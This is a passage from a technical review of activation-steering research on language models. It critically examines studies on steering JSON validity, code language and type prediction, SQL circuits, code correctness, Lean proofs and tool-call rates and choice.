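The first is the choice of examples. The bad ones include both malformed JSON and well-formed JSON with the wrong details, so the vector mixes a difference in syntax with a difference in content. The malformed examples also contain different errors. If one lacks a quotation mark and another has one too many, averaging will tend to cancel what distinguishes each from correct JSON. Stolfo and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without an instruction. This gives a cleaner contrast, but it captures the choice of format rather than validity.

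The second is strength. Vectors added at four layers accumulate in the residual stream. If they point in similar directions, even Panahi's lowest strength of 0.5 adds up to about twice the average difference between good and bad examples, and his highest adds up to twenty times that difference. He does not say which strength gave 24.4%, but he reports that in the combined versions, validity fell steadily as strength rose from 0.5 to 2, and no setting helped. This could mean that the direction was wrong or that all the settings were too strong.

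How much steering a model tolerates also depends on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used difference-in-means vectors with factors of up to 50 on a Gemma model and 80 on a Llama model when steering only the output, but no higher than 3 when steering every token, including the prompt. These factors are not on the same scale as Panahi's, and he does not specify whether he steered the prompt.

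The third is that Panahi reports no control test with a random vector of the same length. Without one, we can't tell whether validity fell from about 87% to about 24% because of the vector's direction or only because of the size of the disturbance.

Panahi also tested his recipe on meaning, using vectors for formality, technical vocabulary and helpfulness, each on 50 prompts at the same four layers. Even at the best strength, formality and vocabulary hardly changed. Helpfulness, as rated by people from 1 to 5, rose from 1.84 to 2.18 (p = 0.042), which is weak evidence after three tests at several strengths each. Panahi interprets the results as partial support for his distinction between meaning and syntax. But the recipe itself may simply be poor, since it failed on two of the three properties of the kind it is supposed to suit.

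The distinction is also in doubt because *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered tense and aspect, which are matters of grammar, although the output sometimes changed topic or degenerated. Tense, like letter case, can stay the same throughout an answer, so a better distinction may be whether the right choice stays fixed or changes from token to token. By that test, brackets and quotation marks would still be hard to control with a constant vector.

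The article's title refers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but its steering experiments did not use them. Panahi mentions his own work with SAE features only in the acknowledgments, where he names a Gemma model but gives no results. The article is a single-author post on a community blog, and nobody seems to have published a replication. It shows that this vector damaged this model, but it is much weaker evidence that steering in general cannot improve JSON.

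There is some evidence on the other side. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used Stolfo and colleagues' method, with its rule for setting the strength, and checked whether the answers to 100 prompts could be loaded as JSON:

| Model | Without steering | With JSON vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% | 69% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 69% | 81% |

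With only 100 prompts, the six-point gain on Llama 3 could be due to chance, but all three models moved in the same direction. The figures do not separate prose answers from broken JSON, so the vector may have made the models choose JSON more often without correcting any syntax errors. Even so, adding a fixed vector raised the share of answers that a program could parse, so such vectors do not necessarily damage a model's syntax.

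## What has been achieved for programs, database queries and proofs?

A well-formed program can still be in the wrong language, declare the wrong type or compute the wrong answer. In code and proofs, software can often detect errors of content as well as form. A type checker can reject an annotation, tests can expose a faulty program, and a proof assistant accepts only valid proofs. Several researchers have used such checks to measure whether steering improves the content of a model's output and not only its form.

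### Choosing a language or library

A request to "implement this function" doesn't specify a programming language, and code models usually answer in Python. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tried to change such defaults in CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used five pairs of options: Python and C++, the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn, the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy, and the C++ libraries STL and Boost.

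For each pair of libraries, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that called for one library, 100 for the other, and 100 neutral ones. For Python and C++, the researchers took 162 problems from an existing benchmark and made neutral versions by deleting the function signature, which reveals the language. To compute the steering vector, they averaged each prompt's activations over its last few tokens, then took the difference between the means for the two libraries or languages. They added this vector to every token at one layer. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to test it, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged which library or language each output used.

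Without steering, neutral prompts mostly produced common choices such as Python and NumPy, and rarely C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering changed these choices in all three models. In CodeGemma, it often determined the choice almost completely. Qwen responded about as strongly, though it moved more easily towards common options than rare ones, and Llama responded more weakly. Steering often overrode even prompts that explicitly asked for the other option. This worked best for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less reliably for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Rahman and colleagues present these results only as charts, which show the pattern more clearly than the size of the effects.

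Like letter case, a programming language should stay the same throughout the output, so it suits a fixed vector.

It is much less clear whether the steered programs work. When Rahman and colleagues raised the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 on CodeGemma's plotting task, more outputs used the target library, but beyond a moderate strength outputs became repetitive or incomplete. The judge checked only the choice of language or library, and the researchers did not measure whether the code was correct. They also chose the layer to steer by counting outputs that used the target, regardless of quality. A program that imports CuPy and then breaks off could therefore count as a success. The yes-or-no label does not suit Matplotlib and Seaborn well, because Seaborn draws its plots with Matplotlib and a normal program may use both.

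### Predicting a type

Python and TypeScript let programmers declare the types of some variables and leave others undeclared. Adding the missing declarations to a large codebase by hand can take years, so researchers have tried to have code models do it. The model has to fill a gap such as this one:

```
def palindrome(s: ____):
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The answer is `str`, because the second line compares `s` with its reverse and the function's name suggests text. A model that reads from left to right would reach the gap before it saw the second line. Some code models therefore train on rearranged files, which contain the text before the gap, then the text after it, and then a marker after which the model writes the missing piece.

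Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, built their contrasting prompts from real files on GitHub. They started with a file in which the model predicted a type correctly, then renamed variables or types, or deleted other type declarations, step by step until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does, so the right answer stays the same. In one 70-line file, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make StarCoderBase-1B predict `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`.

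Lucchetti and Guha read the activations at the marker, the last token before the model writes the type. Their steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for the original and the edited files, and they added it at that token only. Steering worked best in the middle and later layers. For some kinds of edit, steering five neighbouring layers worked much better than steering one, and they used five in their main tests.

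This 2024 version of the study used StarCoderBase models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often steering restored the right type in programs that were not used to compute the vector, with results for a random vector in brackets.

| Edits that caused the error | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% (10%) | 75% (11%) | 84% (7%) | 69% (7%) |
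| Deleted declarations | 48% (20%) | 41% (31%) | 49% (11%) | 39% (18%) |
| Renamed variables | 24% (17%) | 29% (26%) | 20% (11%) | 26% (9%) |
| All three kinds | 36% (16%) | 51% (11%) | 50% (10%) | 40% (4%) |

The researchers kept only prompts that the model got wrong, so every figure would be zero without steering. Even a random vector corrected some of these errors. In the smaller model, steering repaired errors from renamed variables only slightly more often than a random vector did. This may be because a name like `config` is evidence about the type, and a fixed vector cannot restore that evidence after renaming removes it.

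The results for renamed types are more impressive because a vector that only promoted one type could not have reached 90%. The right answer was `dict` in one file and `str` in another, and Lucchetti and Guha allowed no type to appear more than 25 times in a dataset. The later layers must have combined the vector with information about the particular program. Vectors from one language also worked on the other. The Python vector corrected 77% of the TypeScript errors from renamed types, compared with 75% for TypeScript's own vector. Transfer was less complete with all three kinds of edit, where the Python vector corrected 34% and TypeScript's own corrected 51%.

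Lucchetti and Guha argue that the edits stop the model from recognising that it should predict a type, and that the vector restores its ability to do so. The `Repository` example does not fit this explanation well, because the model did write something that looks like a type. It may instead have relied too much on nearby names and too little on how the program used the variable.

In the newer version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) report that the results hold for five models, including instruction-tuned ones, and that steering works better than putting worked examples in the prompt. They still conclude that the models have a type-prediction mechanism, shared between the two languages, that often fails to activate on unfamiliar programs.

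The 2024 accuracy figures don't measure how many correct predictions the same vector would spoil, because the model got all the test prompts wrong before steering. This matters in practice because someone adding types to a codebase doesn't know in advance which predictions need correcting.

### Which components write a database query?

SQL is the usual language for querying databases. To answer "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest", a model has to write `SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC`. The keywords are much the same for every database, but the names must match the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, created a graded set of such tasks in order to study how models perform them:

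| Level | What it adds | Example of the new part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Columns from one table | `SELECT salary FROM employees` |
| 2 | Sorting | `ORDER BY salary DESC` |
| 3 | Counts, averages and the like | `COUNT(id)` |
| 4 | Filters | `WHERE salt LIKE '%z%'` |
| 5 | A second table | `JOIN pairs ON …` |

Each prompt contains a request and the schema of a table. In the basic version, the request uses the exact names from the schema. In a harder version, the request replaces many of these names with synonyms, so the model has to work out that "earnings" refers to the column `salary`. The harder version was necessary because the smallest model was taking a shortcut, copying table names from the schema and column names from the request. Harrasse and colleagues found this by changing names in one part of the prompt at a time.

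The three small models trained on the tasks were TinyStories (33 million parameters, two layers), Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On level 3 with synonyms, TinyStories wrote exactly the expected query 85.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-0.5B 98.9% and Llama-3.2-1B 99.4%.

To find the circuits, the researchers paired each prompt with a corrupted version in which they had replaced one item, such as a table name. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer. If a connection carries the signal $\mathbf{a}_e$ on the original prompt and $\mathbf{a}'_e$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

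$$\Delta_e = (\mathbf{a}'_e - \mathbf{a}_e)\cdot\nabla_e L ,$$

where $L$ measures performance on the task and $\nabla_e L$ is the rate at which it changes with that signal. Like Bushnaq and colleagues' estimate, the formula extrapolates from small changes. Harrasse and colleagues kept the connections that ranked in the top ten consistently over many batches of prompts. They then ablated every attention head that none of these connections touched.

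For TinyStories, which has 32 heads, the results were:

| Model trained on | Tested on | Heads kept | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 | 85.4% |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 19 | 97.6% |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 16 | 74.6% |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | 18 | 78.3% |

These circuits contain about half of the heads and all of the feed-forward layers. In the larger models, the method selected so few heads that accuracy fell to between 5% and 10%. The researchers then kept every layer that contained an important head. That left 14 of Qwen's 24 layers and 14 of Llama's 16, too many to show much about which parts of the model perform the task.

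Harrasse and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the heads and feed-forward layers, picked the features that mattered for the task, and traced them back to components. For TinyStories at level 3, ten heads and all the feed-forward neurons in the first layer recovered 87.7% of the accuracy. The researchers take the overlap between these circuits and the earlier ones as evidence that both methods find real structure. In the first layer, the overlap was higher than for random circuits in three of four comparisons, such as 87.5% against 52.6%, but lower in the fourth comparison, at 70% against 74.9%.

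When the other heads were ablated by replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros, much smaller circuits were enough, including one with a single head. But random circuits of the same size did about as well. The training queries all follow a few templates, so the average output may already contain most of the information needed for a query. Patching results also varied widely, even between prompts of the same kind.

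The logit lens showed that, in the Qwen model trained on level 3, SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers than table names. This suggests that the model computes the form of the query before the table name. If so, an intervention could in principle change one without changing the other. But in TinyStories, the same few first-layer heads ranked highest for both table names and the columns used in sorting, so scaling these heads might well affect both.

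None of these experiments corrected a query. Harrasse and colleagues removed components and swapped activations to see which ones the model needed, but they did not scale a head or add a feature to repair a wrong column name or turn an ascending sort into a descending one. Their results suggest where to intervene in a very small model, but not that intervening would help. Rai and colleagues went further in testing whether intervening helps, though on the simpler task of closing parentheses.

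### Is the whole program right?

A correct program usually requires many correct decisions, so it is hard to see what a single direction for "correct code" could encode. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 2B, using a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contains a description and three tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all three. Without steering, the base model's programs passed 29.9% of the time.

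Tahimic and Cheng recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of the prompt, and compared the problems the model went on to solve with those it failed. They chose one feature to predict wrong programs, based on how much its strength differed between the two groups, and another to steer towards correct programs, based on how much more often it was active in one group than in the other. The best steering feature was active 22 percentage points more often on solved problems than on failed ones.

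The predictor's F1 score was 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng call reliable error detection. It caught 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. But about 70% of all the programs were wrong to begin with. Suppose that 1,000 test programs have the overall pass rate of 29.9%. The reported figures then imply roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged |
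|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 690 | 11 |
| Right programs | 292 | 7 |

The detector flags almost every program as wrong. Flagging all of them would give a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.824, slightly higher than the detector's. A better summary is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong program above a random correct one. This detector's AUROC was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance.

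Tahimic and Cheng also conclude that the model represents errors but not correctness, because a feature for predicting right programs had an F1 score of only 0.504. This comparison has the same problem, because right programs are the minority and calling every program right would score about 0.46. The feature for right programs therefore did better against its baseline than the feature for errors did. Its AUROC was also about 0.6. Neither feature could have reacted to a bug, since the activations came from the prompt, before the model had written any code. At most, the features indicate which problems the model is likely to fail.

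Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the chosen feature's vector at layer 16. In one success, the steered model wrote a proper loop for counting the letters in a string, where the original function had returned zero for every letter. Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the initially incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the initially correct ones.

The two percentages have different denominators, so whether steering helps depends on how many programs are right beforehand. Let $p$ be the original pass rate. Steering every program adds $0.0404(1-p)$ to the pass rate and takes away $0.1466p$. The two are equal when

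$$p = \frac{0.0404}{0.0404 + 0.1466} \approx 0.216 .$$

Steering every program therefore helps only if the pass rate is below about 22%. At a pass rate of 29.9%, it would fix about 28 programs in 1,000 and break about 44, reducing the number of correct programs from 299 to 283. This calculation assumes that the rates of fixing and breaking programs stay the same at other pass rates. They may not, since a model that fails more often may also make errors that are harder to fix.

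The instruction-tuned version of the model stood to gain even less from steering, because it passed 38.4% of the problems and the same vector fixed only 2.93% of its wrong programs. If the rate of damage were unchanged, the break-even point would be about 17%. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error, but this detector would exclude very few correct programs from steering. Weaker steering might do less damage, since they chose the strength that fixed the most programs without counting the ones it broke.

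It is also doubtful that the feature represents correctness. The logit lens shows that it promotes spaces, tabs and comments. Tahimic and Cheng also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for a control feature, but the damaged outputs were often just comments or empty strings. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. That may be right, but removing a direction that makes the model write code at all, correct or not, would produce the same result. In this report's terms, it could be a direction for format choice that occasionally affects content.

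### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. A proof consists mainly of tactics, commands that either prove the current goal or replace it with simpler ones. A language model can propose tactics, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model keeps trying until no goals remain or it reaches a set limit. This check is much stricter than a set of tests because Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the theorem.

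*Activation Steering in Neural Theorem Provers* (Kirtania, 2025) built a steering vector from informal mathematical context. Kirtania took about 10,000 steps from existing proofs and used GPT-4 to add a short account of the ideas involved to each prompt, such as the rules for exponents that apply to the goal. A pair of plain and expanded prompts was useful if the two led the model to different tactics and Lean accepted both. Kirtania assumed, without a separate test, that the tactic from the expanded prompt was better. The vector is the difference in mean activations between expanded and plain prompts. Kirtania added it to every token at one layer and set its strength with Stolfo and colleagues' rule.

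The main test was miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style theorems. An early version of the study reported these success rates for two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Search, no steering | Search, steered | Sampling, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.2% | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 30.3% | 26.8% | 32.4% |

In "search", a program keeps a list of partial proofs and always extends the most promising one. In "sampling", the model makes 32 separate attempts. Kirtania reports a significant improvement over the base models, but this compares steered sampling with unsteered search. When both the steered and unsteered models used search, steering made no difference to Llemma and made InternLM2 worse. The steering vectors did beat random vectors, which reduced success to between 19% and 23%, so their direction mattered, but this doesn't show that they were useful.

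A later version reports a much larger gain on a newer model, InternLM2.5-StepProver. With the largest search budget, it proved 117 theorems without steering and 162 with it, or 48.0% and 66.4%. But these totals don't agree with Kirtania's own count of the proofs by length, shown here in three broad groups:

| Steps in the proof | Without steering | With steering | "Total" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 92 | 96 | 113 |
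| 10 to 30 | 25 | 24 | 38 |
| Over 30 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Sum | 128 | 128 | 162 |

The unsteered model has 128 proofs here, not 117, and the steered model also has 128. Only the last column, which Kirtania does not explain, adds up to 162. It might count the theorems that the model proved with steering, without it, or both ways. In that case, steering gained 34 theorems and lost 34 others, with no net improvement. This would fit Kirtania's remark that failures increased along with new proofs. Alternatively, the second column might leave out the newly proved theorems, in which case the gain would be real. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

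Even if steering does lead to more proofs, it may do so by changing their form. The vector comes from prompts with added explanations, and the steered model writes a plain-English comment before most steps. The comments need not be right for the proof to succeed. In one example, Kirtania describes the comment and the step it introduces as mistaken because they cancel a variable too early, yet the model still completed a proof that Lean accepted. Writing comments might help just by leading the model to try different tactics, in which case a second unsteered run could find some of the same proofs.

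In another example, meant to show better reasoning, the steered proof differs little from the unsteered one. The theorem concerns two numbers whose squares must each be 2 or 3. Both proofs factor the same polynomials and split the problem into the same cases, differing mainly in how they justify the split. The steered proof uses the standard rule that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, while the unsteered one first splits on whether one factor is zero and, if it isn't, deduces that the other is. A fairer test of whether the mathematical content matters would use a second vector built from comments unrelated to the theorem.

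The best candidate for improved reasoning comes from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written for several proof assistants. Using the vector built from Lean data, the steered InternLM2.5 proved one problem in a different system, Rocq, where the unsteered model had proved none. The task is to show that any composite number $n$ can be written as $xy + yz + zx + 1$ with positive whole numbers. The steered model took factors $a$ and $b$ of $n$ and set $x = a-1$, $y = b-1$ and $z = 1$, which gives

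$$(a-1)(b-1) + (b-1) + (a-1) + 1 = ab = n .$$

Finding those values requires insight, but the rest is routine algebra. Kirtania interprets the result as a sign that the vector transfers reasoning strategies from one proof language to another. However, this is a single success on a 1988 problem whose solution may have been in the model's training data, and the same steered model failed to prove the theorem in Lean.

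## Can steering control when and how a model calls a tool?

A long program or proof can fail at any of hundreds of tokens. A tool call is much shorter, and the model settles most of it in the first few tokens. A tool is an outside program, such as a web search or a calendar, that a model uses by writing a structured request. The prompt lists the available tools, with a schema for each one's arguments. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Tokyo, a suitable call is

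```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Tokyo", "when": "tomorrow"}}
```

To write it, the model has to make three decisions:

| Decision | Example of a mistake | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | The model guesses the weather in prose | Format choice |
| Which tool to name | It names `get_news` | Content correctness |
| How to fill the arguments | It leaves out `location`, or writes "Kyoto" | Schema conformance, or content correctness |

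A single fixed vector might control whether the model calls a tool, because the choice is between the same two options for every request. Choosing a tool needs a different vector for each tool. The arguments depend on the request, so a vector computed in advance cannot supply specific values such as the city name "Tokyo".

### Raising and lowering the call rate

Models sometimes guess facts that they should look up, and sometimes use a calculator for sums they can do unaided. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction that controls how readily a model calls any tool (*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*). They gave five models a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a system message that allowed tools but did not require them.

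In the Qwen3 models, the same special token opens every tool call, so its probability at the start of the answer measures the tendency to call a tool. For each type of question, Chen and colleagues took the 10% of questions with the highest probability and the 10% with the lowest, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. They added this vector at one layer, at every token.

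Without steering, the five models called a tool on between 7% and 83% of questions. Subtracting twice the vector brought all five to 0%. Adding twice the vector raised Qwen3-4B from 7% to 82% and the other four to 100%. Any response with the opening token counted as a call, so some of the counted calls were unusable. At high strengths, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b sometimes named tools that did not exist, and Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls at a strength of 3.

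Steering with the vector mostly left the model's choice of tool unchanged. When Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B at a strength of 2, all its calls on factual questions went to the search tool, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on string and date problems went to Python. Subtracting the vector also suppressed calls to six tools that were not used to build it, including e-mail and SQL. It reduced the log-probability of opening a call by 20 to 27, compared with 17 to 23 for vectors built for each tool. This comparison covered only suppression, so it does not show how well the vector induces calls to new tools.

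On factual questions about obscure subjects, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The paper's comparison of all five models gives lower top scores, between 44% and 52%. Almost any method that made the model search would have helped, because it could answer so few of these questions from memory.

A better vector would add searches only where the model lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues report that steering induced more searches on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. They also removed the direction from Gemma 4 E4B's activations, and the search rate rose from 95% to 99% on questions about obscure subjects and from 69% to 97% on questions about well-known ones. They conclude that the direction carries the information that separates the two groups. But when both rates are so close to 100%, the gap between them must be small, whatever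 the direction carries.

Clamping gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues set every activation to the same projection on the direction and raised that projection in steps. Gemma's call rate rose from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 1% to 16%. They suggest that clamping erases differences between questions, which the model needs. Clamping may also have been weaker than addition, because they measured its strength in standard deviations and the strength of addition in multiples of the vector.

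### A default tendency to call

Removing the direction made both models call more often, which suggests that it normally suppresses calls. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked more closely at how this might happen, using pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to *write* a function and answered in prose when asked to *discuss* it. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast, using 300 to build a vector and 200 to test it.

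Activation patching located the decision to call a tool at layer 24. Replacing the activation at the last prompt token with its value from the "write" version of the prompt made the model open a call on every "discuss" prompt. Adding the difference in mean activations between "write" and "discuss" prompts at the same place had the same effect, and subtracting it from the activations on "write" prompts stopped every call.

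Gong and colleagues then tried the vector in other settings, with results for a random vector of the same length in brackets:

| Setting | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, SQL and e-mail | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Multi-turn telecoms tasks from τ²-Bench | 36.7% (1.5%) | 70.0% (0.0%) |
| Requests that only imply a need for a tool | 93.1% | Not tested |

The vector was rescaled for each domain in the web, SQL and e-mail requests. The τ²-Bench tasks are the hardest test, with prompts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and 16 to 43 tools, and the vector still had a large effect there. The random controls are strong evidence that the vector's direction matters. However, the figures measure only whether the first token opens a call, not whether the induced calls were valid or useful.

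According to Gong and colleagues, the prompt makes the model call a tool by default, and the vector is the reverse of a signal that suppresses this default. The average probability of a call was 85% on neutral requests but 0.4% on requests with verbs such as "discuss". Without the template that shows how to format a call, the model almost never called a tool. With the template alone, it nearly always did, whichever verb the request contained. Adding the tool descriptions made the decision depend on the request.

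Gong and colleagues looked for the signal that suppresses tool calls using transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward layer with a small number of active features. They found features in layers 21 to 23 that make a tool call less likely, and verbs such as "discuss" activate these features more than verbs such as "write" do. They report the same mechanism in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

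How strongly the model defaults to calling a tool depends on the wording of the prompt. Given a coding task with no instruction, the model called a tool only 32.3% of the time, and adding a verb such as "write" raised this to 100%. Such verbs may therefore strengthen an existing tendency to call the tool.

### Vectors taken at headings

The researchers who studied call rates had found less orderly results in an earlier paper, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). They told five Llama and Mistral models to start each step of an answer with a heading such as `### Reasoning`, `### Code` or `### Search`. For each tool, they took the average activation at the `###` before a reasoning step and subtracted the average at the `###` before a call to that tool. Adding this difference to the activation at a new `###` should make the model reason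 instead of calling the tool.

They tested code calls on maths problems and searches on questions that need up-to-date information. The table gives the average number of calls per question and the accuracy, before and after steering:

| Model | Code calls | Maths accuracy | Searches | Accuracy on current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
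| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

Adding the direction stopped most code calls on maths questions, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy on questions about current facts fell by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing searches, but Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points without searching any less, so adding the direction must also have reduced accuracy in some other way. When they removed the direction instead, all five models made more calls, and accuracy again fell on both kinds of question.

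The best direction for prediction was not the best for steering, as in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment. On Llama-3.1-70B, a linear classifier separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, but the model still made 1.24 tool calls per question when steered with the classifier's direction. It made 0.24 when steered with the difference in means and 1.68 with a random vector.

One small test on Llama-3.1-8B replaced the headings with actions written in JSON. The vector taken from headings still reduced tool calls by 64%, and accuracy hardly changed. A vector taken from the JSON version reduced calls by 73%, but accuracy fell from 33.0% to 1.0% because the model often wrote malformed JSON. Some of the 73% reduction may therefore come from broken calls rather than decisions not to use a tool.

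### One direction or several?

In the heading study, no single direction appeared to encode tool use. The activations before tool headings should all lie on the same side of such a direction, but they were widely spread, often in two clusters. The vectors for writing code, searching and asking the user a question also differed, with cosine similarities between 0.32 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The largest tenth of the entries in any two vectors overlapped by only 11% to 23%.

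Chen and colleagues take this to mean that different tools have largely separate internal signatures, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 5%, so the vectors do have something in common. Some of the similarity, however, arises because every vector is measured from the same reasoning state. If that state and the states for two tools were unrelated and equally long, the two vectors would still have a similarity of 0.5.

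They explain the irregularity by saying that the prompt describes the tools, so the model's weights hold no fixed direction for them. They suggest that steering still works because the heading concentrates the decision in one token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the call-rate study the model also learned about the tools only from the prompt, yet one direction worked for all of them.

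The difference probably comes more from what each vector contrasts. In the call-rate study, the first token determines only whether to call a tool, and the vector averages over three tools, which cancels much of what is specific to each tool. With headings, the same `###` precedes reasoning and every tool, and the next word determines both whether to call a tool and which one. A vector for code should then differ from one for search. The heading vectors also come from different models, from points midway through a task, and from text written by GPT-4o. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

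The two findings are compatible because vectors for different tools can share a component that controls calling and still differ in other ways. Averaging over tools would bring out the shared component.

### Switching to another tool

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (May 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues studied which tool a model names, rather than whether it calls one. They wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the activation at that point over two requests that needed the tool. To read the model's choice from its activation on a new request, they picked the tool whose average was most similar.

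On a public benchmark of function calls, this method identified the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests in three instruction-tuned models. The models wrote the right name at least 90% of the time. A small text encoder given only the request scored 81%, so the activations may mostly reflect the topic of the request rather than a decision about which tool to call.

Steering is a better test. Write $\mathbf{m}_a$ and $\mathbf{m}_b$ for the vectors of the current tool and the wanted one. Wu and colleagues changed the activation $\mathbf{x}$ once, at the last layer, before the model wrote the name:

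$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + 0.7\,(\mathbf{m}_b - \mathbf{m}_a).$$

Steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors switched the call in at most three pairs.

Many of the failures occur because a change at the last layer affects only the next token, and four of the 15 tool names begin with the token `get`. If the model was already going to write `get_weather`, steering towards `get_news` promotes `get`, which the model would have written anyway. This limits success to 165 pairs, or 79%, and the three best models reached 161 to 163.

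Results on real tools were weaker. On 15 programming interfaces from ToolBench, steering moved 87% to 100% of calls to the right domain, such as finance, but only 23% to 37% to the right tool. It never switched a call between sampled tools in the same domain, or between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`.

Most of these tests made a model choose a tool that the request did not need, whereas in practice the aim would be to correct a wrong choice. Wu and colleagues came closer to this on twenty airline tasks by replacing the model's choice with the tool read from its activations. The success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, so the reading is not yet reliable enough to override the model's choice.

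### Does the vector only promote the name?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a steering vector switches tool calls just by raising the logit of the new tool's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. They built a direction from the unembedding vectors of the tool names and compared it with the steering vector at each layer of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vector switched more calls in the middle layers, but the direction built from the names worked at least as well at the last layer.

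They also removed the steering vector's components along the directions that promote the fifteen tools' names, then rescaled it to its original length. The resulting vector has almost no direct effect on the names' logits. At the last layer, it switched at most two of the 210 pairs. At the middle layers where the original vector had its largest advantage, 92% to 100% of the original vector's switches remained.

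So in the middle layers, the vector must act through later heads and neurons that turn it into a name. This is good evidence that the vector captures part of the choice itself. Steering was still most effective at the last layer, where the vector does little more than make names more likely.

### Intervening only when a failure is likely

Steering every request with the same vector prevents useful calls along with unnecessary ones. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tried to avoid this with PRISMS, a system that steers only when a detector predicts a mistake. They tested it on six Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

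The detectors predict whether a model will omit a needed call or make an unnecessary one, using a weighted sum of the contributions of selected feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt. One or two neurons are enough to predict omitted calls, and two to 16 are enough for unnecessary calls, though the working detectors mostly use a few dozen. Their AUROC is high, between 0.90 and 1.00, partly because Ke and colleagues left out prompts on which the model's eight sampled answers disagreed, which are probably the hardest to predict. Random sets of the same number of neurons did almost as well as the selected ones.

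The steering involves thousands of neurons. At each layer, Ke and colleagues subtracted the neurons' average contribution in failed cases from their average in correct cases to get steering vectors. One set of vectors is meant to prevent unnecessary calls and another to prevent missing ones. If neither detector fires, the model runs unchanged.

| Model and method | Unnecessary calls | Required calls made correctly |
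|---|---|---|
| Six-model average, no steering | 13.1% | 68.9% |
| Six-model average, PRISMS | 2.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, PRISMS | 3.4% | 91.1% |
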